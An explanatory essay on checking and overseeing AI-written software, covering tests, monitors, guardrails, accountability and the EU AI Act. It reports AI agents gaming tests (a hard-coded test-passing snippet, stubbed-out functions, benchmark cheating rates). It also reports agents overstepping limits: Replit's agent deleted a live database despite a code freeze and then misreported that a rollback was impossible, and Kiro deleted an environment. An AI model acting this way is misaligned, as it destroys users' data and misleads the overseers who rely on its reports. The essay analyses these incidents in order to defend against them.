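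Tests check whether the software does what the specification requires. The manager can run the most important one by hand. The manager creates two made-up patients, logs in as one, opens a booking and copies its web address, then logs in as the other in a different browser and pastes the address there. The site should refuse to show the booking. It should also refuse if the manager logs out or changes the booking number in the address by one. This test takes about ten minutes and would expose the leaky booking page. It wouldn't expose a database that strangers can query without going through the site's pages, which was the flaw registered in 2025 for Lovable sites.

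The agent can turn this into an automated test that runs after every change. But as Wang and colleagues point out, when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. If the agent wrongly treats every booking as open to any logged-in patient, it may write a page that allows this and a test that passes when it happens. Tests can also go out of date. Lyu and colleagues found teams treating old tests as the standard simply because they existed, even when the agent's solution was better than the one the tests were written for.

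An agent can also satisfy a test without achieving its purpose. Suppose the test has a made-up stranger ask for booking 1042. This code would pass:

```
if number == 1042 and visitor == "test-stranger":
    refuse()
else:
    show(booking)
```

Every other booking remains open to everyone. Something similar happened during the Bun port. Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, and it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this within a few hours by changing the instructions, but only because he was reading the output and understood what had gone wrong.

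How often agents cheat varies greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than tampering with tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The figures also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

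The operator in the healthcare case couldn't trust the tests, so they deliberately recreated a fault and confirmed that the test meant to detect it failed. The clinic manager can do the same in a test copy of the software by asking the agent to remove the rule about bookings, then running the tests. If every test still passes, none of them checks the rule.

Another precaution is to stop the agent from editing the tests, or to hide some of them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Hidden tests barely improved detection, but an AI model that judged the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases. The tasks were programming puzzles, so hidden tests may be more useful on larger projects.

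### A second AI and a limited release

An AI reviewer can read a million lines of code, which no person will do, but it needs some independence from the agent that wrote them. In both Sumner's project and the healthcare case, the reviewing agents started without the coding agent's reasoning. But in both projects the coding agent and its routine reviewers came from the same family of models, so they could miss the same errors. Asking models from several companies may therefore be worthwhile for important decisions, although nobody has measured how much this helped the healthcare operator.

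A reviewer can also miss problems in code it isn't shown. If it gets only the latest change, it may approve a new permission check without noticing that 11 older functions still lack one, as happened in one of the apps in the audit. The healthcare operator therefore also ordered wider audits, in which newly started agents examined larger parts of the system. A specific request such as "Find a way for one patient to see another's booking" probably also works better than "check this code", because it specifies which harm to look for.

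Staged release gives new software to a small group before everyone else. Sumner treated merging the Rust code and releasing it as separate steps. Bun's team offered the code through an early-release channel, and Anthropic put it into Claude Code from 17 June, before Bun's own full release. Willison (2026) confirmed Anthropic's use of it in July by finding the unreleased version number inside a copy of Claude Code. Claude Code runs on millions of devices, so the early group was very large, but problems could still surface there before the new version became standard for everyone who uses Bun directly.

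A trial reveals only faults that occur during it. If a fault appears in one session out of every 1,000, a trial of 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of showing it:

```
1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10
```

A trial needs about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 sessions on average. Six receptionists using a clinic's new calendar for a week would therefore notice if it lost appointments every afternoon, but they would probably miss a fault that appears only when the clocks change.

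Somebody also has to notice the fault and report it. A crash is obvious, but a patient who sees someone else's booking may simply close the page. For leaks, a staged release mainly helps by putting fewer people's records at risk while the flaw remains undiscovered.

### Monitors and backups

Monitoring continues the checking after release, and it was where the healthcare operator's system failed most clearly. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 15 of 20 checks pass and the other five never start, such a report shows a pass rate of 100%.

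A monitor that could act on its own findings caused the most serious incident. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, causing an outage that disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor had only been able to raise an alarm, its error would have wasted a few minutes of someone's time.

The operator could judge a booking form by trying it in staging, but had to rely on reports from other software to know whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. These hidden properties are the hardest for a person who can't read code to check, but some can be made visible. The clinic manager can regularly restore last night's backup into a test copy and look for yesterday's bookings. A report can show how many checks should have run next to how many did. For its first few months, a new monitor can send alerts to a person instead of making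 repairs itself.

Rollback needs the same kind of rehearsal. Despite its gaps, it can limit the damage from a bad release if somebody has checked beforehand that it works.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit and had told its agent not to make changes. The agent deleted the production database anyway. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration, but that some of the deleted data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

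The freeze was only text in a conversation, and nothing prevented the agent from violating it. According to heise online, Replit at the time used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, so any mistake during development could reach live data. Lyu and colleagues heard similar stories from professionals. In one, thousands of helper agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home folder. Of the people the researchers surveyed, 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by restricting an agent's access.

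Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones that weekend and was preparing staging environments. Masad also said Replit already had a one-click restore. A new planning-only mode would let users discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad also promised to enforce code freezes.

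The separation, which is now part of how Replit works, matters most because it doesn't depend on the user giving the right instruction or on the agent following it. The agent also gave mistaken advice about rollback. After an accident, the user should therefore look for backups in the platform's own recovery tools or ask its support staff, since an agent may be wrong about what is possible.

### Guardrails for people who do not code

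Separate databases are one of several guardrails that protect people who build software without knowing how to code. The app-building platform can supply the first four in this table, and an employer has to arrange most of the rest.

| Guardrail | What it does for the clinic | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private by default | Only invited staff can open the site until the manager deliberately publishes it | The site has to become public eventually, along with any flaws |
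| Separate test and live databases | The agent works with made-up bookings and cannot delete real ones | Faulty code reaches the real bookings after publication |
| Managed login and secrets | The platform checks passwords and keeps access keys out of the code | A patient who has logged in correctly may still see other people's bookings |
| Scan before publication | Software looks for known weaknesses and can block publication | The scanner does not know who is entitled to see which booking |
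| Approved hosting | The site runs on an account that the clinic controls and can shut down | The code is no safer than before |
| Register of apps with named owners | The clinic knows which apps exist, what data they hold and who looks after them | Entries go out of date when people change jobs |
| Route to professional review | A programmer examines the parts that could do the most harm | Reviewers have too little time to read everything |

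Privacy by default helps most with software that never needs to be public. If the personnel officer's ranking tool has a faulty permission check but only four colleagues can reach it, the fault exposes applications to those four people instead of the whole internet. The clinic's site does need to be public, so the main benefit there is that someone has to decide to publish it. At that point the platform can run a scan, and the manager can try the test with two made-up patients.

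Scans are good at finding faults that look the same in every program, such as a password written into the code or a package with a known weakness. They can also detect that a database has no access rules. Judging whether the rules are right is much harder, because that depends on how the organization using the app works. A scan of a clinic's app, for example, can't determine whether receptionists should see the reason for a visit or only the time, so "no problems found" doesn't mean that the app is safe to publish.

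A guardrail protects careless users only if the platform enforces it for everyone, or at least turns it on by default. Replit's database separation meets that standard, but about half of the protections that Zhu and colleagues confirmed in coding agents did not. Non-programmers are unlikely to look for a setting they have never heard of, so a clinic choosing a platform should ask which protections are on without anyone having to enable them.

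Professional review is the most time-consuming of the employer's three guardrails. The median app in Deng and colleagues' collection had 8,254 lines, which would take more than 20 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. An organisation with 50 such apps would need about 1,030 hours, over half a year of one person's work, and the agents might rewrite the apps in the meantime. Reviewers can achieve more by reading only the code that controls who can see or change what, and where the app stores its secrets. If that came to 500 lines per app, all 50 would take about 63 hours.

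The builder can make this review easier by supplying the three-sentence specification, a list of the data the app holds and the results of any hands-on tests. A programmer who knows nothing about the clinic can then compare the code with what the manager intended. The reviewer can also explain a risk in terms the manager can act on, for example that former employees can still log in.

### Do controls drive people to unapproved tools?

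Employers have long called software that staff use without approval "shadow IT". AI app builders make it easier to create, because an employee needs only a browser and perhaps a credit card. Lovable says that staff often brought its product into large companies themselves, which suggests that this is already common, although Lovable benefits from saying so.

Opponents of strict controls argue that such controls will make the problem worse. If getting a tool approved takes a form, a meeting and a three-week wait, the personnel officer can instead build the ranking tool on a personal account in one evening. The job applications are then stored on a service the employer has no contract with, and nobody else can shut the tool down if the officer leaves. This argument is plausible, because many users of coding agents turned off approval prompts when the two-second clicks became a nuisance. People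 will probably try to avoid a three-week wait too.

The usual reply is that employers should make the approved route easier than the alternatives. An approved platform can offer a login that staff already have, test data, and hosting at no cost to the employee's department. When someone publishes an app there, the platform can automatically add it to the register and list that person as the owner. The employer at least knows the app exists, and can scan it, warn its owner or take it offline. An app on a personal account gets none of this support or oversight, even if it is well written.

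The argument is strong for guardrails that work without the user's attention, although nobody seems to have tested whether easy approved routes reduce the use of unapproved ones. Separate databases and private defaults take the builder almost no effort, so they give little reason to use unapproved tools. Waiting for a professional reviewer takes time, but employers can limit the delay by letting people build and share small internal tools freely, and asking for review only when an app is about to become public or handle sensitive data.

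Ease has a drawback too, because it encourages people to build more apps. A company might end up with hundreds of registered tools that nobody has checked. That is still better than hundreds it doesn't know about, provided that someone reads the entries. The personnel officer's tool could pass every security scan, but an employer who read "ranks job applicants" in its entry would know that it needs a different kind of check.

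## Who should answer when AI-built software does harm?

Suppose the clinic's register lists the manager as the owner of the booking site, and the site then leaks a patient's reason for visiting. The clinic knows whom to ask for an explanation, but the manager isn't necessarily to blame. An AI model wrote the faulty page, an app platform published it without flagging the fault, and the clinic saved money by not hiring a programmer. The law may eventually settle who pays, but the clinic has to decide much earlier whom it will hold accountable, because that decision affects how carefully each person works.

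### Five candidates and four conditions

The candidates are the builder, who describes the software and decides what it should do; the approver, who allows an action or a release; the employer; the app platform; and the company that developed the AI model. One person can fill two of these roles, as the clinic manager does by both building a site and approving its release.

Holding somebody accountable is fair to the extent that they meet four conditions:

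- **Knowledge:** they knew about the danger or could reasonably have found out.
- **Control:** they could have prevented or limited the harm.
- **Authority to refuse:** they could have said no without suffering for it.
- **Benefit:** they gain from the activity.

The first two conditions go back at least to Aristotle, who thought that ignorance and force could both excuse an act. Authority to refuse matters mostly at work, where someone may have a "reject" button but face pressure to approve because their boss has promised the release for Friday. Benefit is different because profiting from something doesn't show that a person caused it. The idea is that whoever gains from a risky activity should bear some of its losses.

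The knowledge condition for responsibility has to include what people could have found out. Otherwise people could avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, and those who vibe code would have a reason to read even less of the code.

The table applies the conditions to the leaky booking page. It assumes that the clinic asked a colleague of the manager to approve publication.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Control | Authority to refuse | Benefit |
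|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (the manager) | Cannot read the code, but could find the leak with two made-up patients | Can change the site or take it down | Yes, unless the clinic has fixed the launch date | Easier work, perhaps |
| Approver (the colleague) | Only what the request shows | One yes or no | Only if the clinic accepts delays | Usually none |
| Employer (the clinic) | Knows what data the site holds and can ask how staff built it | Sets the rules, the time and the budget for review | Full | Saves the cost of a programmer |
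| App platform | Can see which flaws recur across its apps, but not this clinic's privacy rules | Sets the defaults and scans, and can take the site offline | Can refuse to publish | Subscription fees |
| Model developer | Can test how often its model writes such flaws, but has probably never seen this site | Can improve the model, but not repair this page | Can restrict or withhold the model | Fees for use |

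The employer comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and it decides how far its staff meet them. If the clinic gives the colleague ten minutes to approve a site and complains about any delay, the colleague has little knowledge of the site and no real authority to refuse. In that case, the clinic should answer for the approval.

The platform and the model developer have a weaker link to any one leak but a stronger link to a pattern of leaks. No single clinic could have noticed that many Lovable sites had inadequate database rules in 2025, or repaired them all. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, a short request for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which known flaws came back. A platform could add that request to every project, so it should have to explain why it hasn't.

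### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

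One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice for this situation, and they had to take control when the speed readings were already unreliable. Blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves out the people who designed this arrangement.

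A developer who has approved 200 routine commands and then approves a destructive one is in a similar position. The decision is nominally theirs, although somebody else chose the wording and number of approval prompts and the agent's permissions.

But not everyone who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live site and years of course data. He later recovered them with help from Amazon's support staff. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. That seems a fair judgement. He understood the system, could have kept the checks, had no boss rushing him as far as anyone has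 reported, and benefited from the time saved. The clinic manager might say the same about the booking site, but that judgement would be much less fair.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that they have two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies also legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody would accept without it, and then shifts the blame for the system's mistakes to front-line staff.

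A promise of human oversight could easily help get the personnel officer's ranking tool approved without protecting any applicant. The employer's lawyer worries that the AI might rank applicants unfairly, somebody replies that a human makes the final decision, and the project goes ahead. The officer then has one afternoon to look through several hundred ranked applications and mostly follows the ranking. If an applicant complains, the officer is still the one who officially made the decision.

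Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. This asks a lot of a small employer, but the employer could run a simpler test by slipping ten deliberately misranked applications into the pile and counting how many the officer notices. If the officer finds nearly all of them, the employer has some evidence that the oversight works, and Green's objection is much weaker in that case.

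### The case for a named person

Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that sharing responsibility gives everyone an excuse. An AI model can't lose its job or pay compensation. When five parties share responsibility, each can assume that another one checked the software, and each can blame the others when a victim complains. A single named person knows in advance that they will have to answer for any harm, which gives them a reason to be careful.

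Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than the others. Accountability gave them a reason to check the computer's advice, but they also had reliable instruments to check it against. An approver who sees only an unfamiliar shell command can worry more about it without understanding it any better.

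Too much individual blame also causes problems. People who expect punishment may hide mistakes or refuse anything unusual, and an employer that can blame a junior engineer has less reason to fix the permissions. The best argument for naming a person therefore supports choosing someone who meets the conditions, or changing the job until they do. The employer still has to answer for how it set up the job.

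### Two accounts of what went wrong at Amazon

Amazon builds coding agents, sells them and has its own engineers use them, so it can be employer, toolmaker and platform in the same incident. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, one of these agents, had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that nobody had to give the second approval such changes normally need. A senior employee called the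 outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

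The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December incident agree that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon doesn't deny that an AI tool was involved, though it called that a coincidence. The accounts differ on whether the agent's freedom to act was part of the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but a person might not have chosen to. Neither account establishes whether an engineer approved the deletion when prompted or had switched the prompts off, which would greatly affect how much blame the engineer deserves.

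"User error" is also an odd name for a permission that was broader than expected. Somebody set up that role, and the engineer may not have known how much access it gave. Amazon's own remedy was to change the organisation's rules by making peer review mandatory for access to production.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. One locked customers out of checkout for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times reported that a briefing note had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes and other factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. The newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI.

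Amazon denied most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the error spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. The company also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Some later commentary, such as Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still presents the extra senior reviews as fact.

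Each account, if true, implies a different repair.

| Account | What went wrong | Who should change what |
|---|---|---|
| December, Financial Times | An agent acted with an engineer's full permissions and no second approval | AWS managers should give agents narrower permissions and require a second person; the toolmaker should treat deletion as a special case |
| December, Amazon | One role had permissions that were too broad | Whoever manages access should narrow the roles, whether or not AI is involved |
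| March, Financial Times | Engineers used AI in new ways before the company had safeguards for them | Senior engineers should review AI-assisted changes, and managers should give them time for it |
| March, Amazon | An engineer trusted bad advice, and the systems let one error spread | Teams should update old documentation and limit how far any single mistake can reach |

Amazon may have tightened its checks without creating the disputed rule. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* relays reports of a temporary programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. Basing extra checks on a system's importance would be consistent with Amazon's denial, and would be better policy than basing them on whether AI was used. An engineer who reads an AI's advice and then types the command may not consider the change AI-assisted, and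 a rule covering only AI-assisted changes gives people a reason not to mention the AI.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, have tried asking people to disclose their use of AI. The rule grew partly out of a patch by Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer at Nvidia, who didn't disclose that an AI had written all of it. The patch passed review and testing but made part of the kernel slower. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, admitted that the patch hadn't been properly reviewed, partly because it wasn't labeled as AI-written, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted on SoylentNews.

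Levin then pushed for a written policy at the maintainers' 2025 summit, and the resulting policy shipped with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports. Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag when AI had helped, but many didn't. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, had the tag during most of the Linux 7.3 development cycle. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now use AI. If AI had helped with only half of the changes, 44% of the untagged ones would have been AI-assisted, so a reviewer could infer very little from a missing tag.

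Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash against AI users. At least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches, according to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*. In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and Levin posted the change that removed it. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. Torvalds replied that tools are the wrong thing to regulate: "I expect people to understand what they are doing." Those at the summit still suggested that contributors use the message introducing a patch to explain how they made it.

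The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions the tag but keeps the stricter part of the policy. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, where a developer certifies that they have the right to contribute the code, and an AI agent must not add this line. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

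This works as a model because kernel contributors largely meet the four conditions. They can read the code, nobody in the project sets a deadline for sending it, and they get the credit. Maintainers can ignore or reject whatever they don't trust. But many contributors work for companies that want their patches accepted, so they may have less authority to refuse an employer than to refuse Torvalds.

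NetBSD, another free operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024. Its guidelines at the time presumed such code was "tainted", meaning its copyright status was doubtful, and required written approval from the project's core team before anyone could add it. A ban gives maintainers a simple reason to reject code and saves them from reviewing code that its submitter doesn't understand. But it depends on contributors' honesty even more than the Linux tag did, because an undeclared AI patch can look just like any other. The developers of Mesa, a graphics library, allow generated code but require contributors to understand what they submit, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026).

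The clinic can't copy the kernel's rule unchanged, because a manager who can't read code would have to give up the project or falsely sign that they had reviewed it. The clinic could instead require two signatures. The manager would sign for the purpose of the site, the data it holds and the tests they ran by hand, and a programmer would sign for the code that controls access to bookings.

### Owners, sign-offs and logs

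Naming an owner for the software is the easiest measure, and it ensures that a complaint reaches somebody. It achieves little more unless the owner can also shut the software down, get money for repairs and hand the job over properly when they leave.

Requiring a sign-off means that a person makes a decision before any harm occurs, but that person needs time to review the work. A senior engineer who has to approve everything that several junior colleagues produce with AI can only skim it, and is then responsible for code that nobody has read carefully. Fixing AI output is already a considerable burden on senior staff. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said it used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. An employer that wants reviewers to check code carefully has to limit how much each one receives,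 or tell them which parts they are responsible for.

The reviewer also needs to be able to reject AI-written changes, which is harder in a company that rewards people for using AI. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). But in new guidelines in October 2026, Amazon told managers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes and called it "a finding, not a failing" when current AI tools don't help with someone's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*. An engineer who can safely say that AI tools don't help can probably also reject an AI-written change without looking slow or old-fashioned.

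Action logs are more reliable than memory for showing what happened, but they can be misleading. If an agent works with an engineer's permissions, as the Financial Times reported happened at Amazon, the log may show the engineer's name next to an action the agent chose. Giving each agent its own identity would prevent this confusion and let the employer narrow the agent's access without restricting the engineer.

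### What a recorded click proves

Suppose the clinic's only record of the decision to publish is this line:

```
14:32:07  publish site  approved by: clinic-manager
```

The line proves that somebody using the manager's account pressed a button. It doesn't show what was on the screen, whether the manager understood it, how long they had, or what would have happened if they had refused. It is also poor evidence of judgement, because the testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands too. It is mainly useful to someone who wants to show afterwards that the manager was responsible.

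The kernel's instructions for fixing bugs with AI suggest a better kind of record. The AI assistant has to try to create a small program that demonstrates the bug, check that the fix works, and state openly what it could not build or test. It must never send anything itself. One kernel developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, also proposed noting what the AI had done, such as design, code or tests, which tells a reviewer more than the name of a model. A record for the booking site might look like this:

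```
Purpose:     patients book visits; each sees only their own bookings
AI's part:   wrote all the code and the automated tests
Tested:      second made-up patient and logged-out visitor both refused
Not tested:  whether strangers can query the database directly
Code read:   access rules only, by an outside programmer, 2 hours
Decision:    manager approves; clinic director accepts the untested risk
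```

The fourth line is probably the most valuable. The director learns from it about a specific gap before publication, so if patients' data leak through the database, the director can't say that nobody knew. It also gives the manager a reason to ask for another test.

An agent could fill in such a form without doing any of the work, and the result would probably sound convincing. The record should therefore include tests that others can rerun, and a person should repeat a few of them. The clinic should also keep earlier versions of the record. Someone who deletes a possible cause from an incident document, as reportedly happened at Amazon, may be correcting a mistake or protecting the company, and outsiders can tell which only if both versions survive.

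If every small edit required filling in six lines, people would soon do it without thinking, so the form makes sense only for decisions such as making the software public or starting to collect patient data. The form should also have room for a refusal. If the programmer asks for another day to check the database and the director says no, the record should include both the request and the answer.

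## What does the law require, and of whom?

The clinic director can accept a risk on the clinic's behalf, but patients can still sue and regulators can still impose fines. The European Union's most detailed rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. From December 2027, Article 14 may well cover the personnel officer's ranking tool. It won't cover the clinic's booking site, although a data leak there could do serious harm. For that site, the clinic has to comply with other laws, mainly on data protection.

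### The finished system decides

The AI Act applies to AI systems, a term that in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The booking site follows fixed instructions to look up an appointment and show it, so it isn't an AI system even if an AI wrote all of its code. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that not every software application falls under the Act.

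Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. If a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, needs an outside safety assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it. A system can also be high-risk if it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit checks, law enforcement and border control.

Writing software isn't on that list. Article 14 therefore doesn't require anyone to read AI-written code or approve a coding agent's actions, and a company could let an agent publish to production unattended without breaching it. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before people used agents this way, but there is a reasonable case for basing the rule on use. An unfair ranking harms an applicant equally whether a person or an AI wrote the tool. Regulators also don't have to find out who wrote the code,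 which the Linux maintainers couldn't do reliably even with a disclosure tag. The drawback is that a program made dangerous by ordinary bad code can fall outside the "high-risk" category.

The ranking tool is different because it contains an AI model and helps decide who gets a job. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, classes tools that rank candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override the result, because the ranking is still a main input to the decision. Splitting the tool into one program that scores applicants and another that sorts the scores probably wouldn't avoid that classification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

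The officer could build a tool that does less. The Commission's examples exempt tools that only organise CVs into a searchable database or only schedule interviews. An employer that relies on such an exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The guidelines are a draft and not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

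### When the employer becomes the provider

The Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority.

An employer that buys a ranking tool is normally only a deployer. If its personnel officer builds the tool, the employer is probably both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The employer might object that it isn't a provider because an internal tool carries nobody's name or trademark, but reading the law that way would exempt many in-house systems and make the reference to own use almost pointless.

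An employer can also become a provider by changing what an existing system is for. If the officer sets up a general AI assistant to rank applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties for that use. The assistant's maker may have provider's duties too. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A clause forbidding use in recruitment isn't enough if the maker's advertising shows recruiters using the product.

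When a new provider takes over the role, the original provider must help it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to supply documentation, information about known limitations, and technical access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Toolmakers have an obvious reason to include that clause, and an employer that ignores it may have to comply without their help.

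The employer would have to manage the tool's risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the tool conforms to the Act. Small companies can use a simplified documentation form, but somebody still has to explain how the tool works, and a personnel officer who accepted the code without reading it can't easily do that.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter interviewing the top five applicants without opening any other application.

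Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that rejects applicants automatically needs more oversight than one that suggests an order for reading applications. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies the list to the ranking tool.

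| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for the personnel officer |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | Knows that the tool handles career breaks badly, and can see if its rankings suddenly change |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Has learned how easily people follow a ranking, and reads some applications before seeing their rank |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 is a place in an order and not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
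| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can move an applicant up or ignore the list without asking anyone |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Can halt the tool without leaving half of the rejection emails sent |

The list doesn't require a person to approve every output, and it doesn't specify how many mistakes the person has to catch.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second person can see the first one's answer, much of that benefit may disappear. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where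 it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exempts some of the cases in which a false match does the most damage.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to the conditions for holding an approver accountable. An employer that gives the personnel officer one afternoon for several hundred applications would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

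The deployer must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must immediately report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Systematic discrimination against applicants could therefore be reportable even if the software never malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

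The employer would have to tell the applicants that it was using the ranking tool on them, even though they may never see it. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers any AI system, including a coding agent that a clinic uses. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and the context. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

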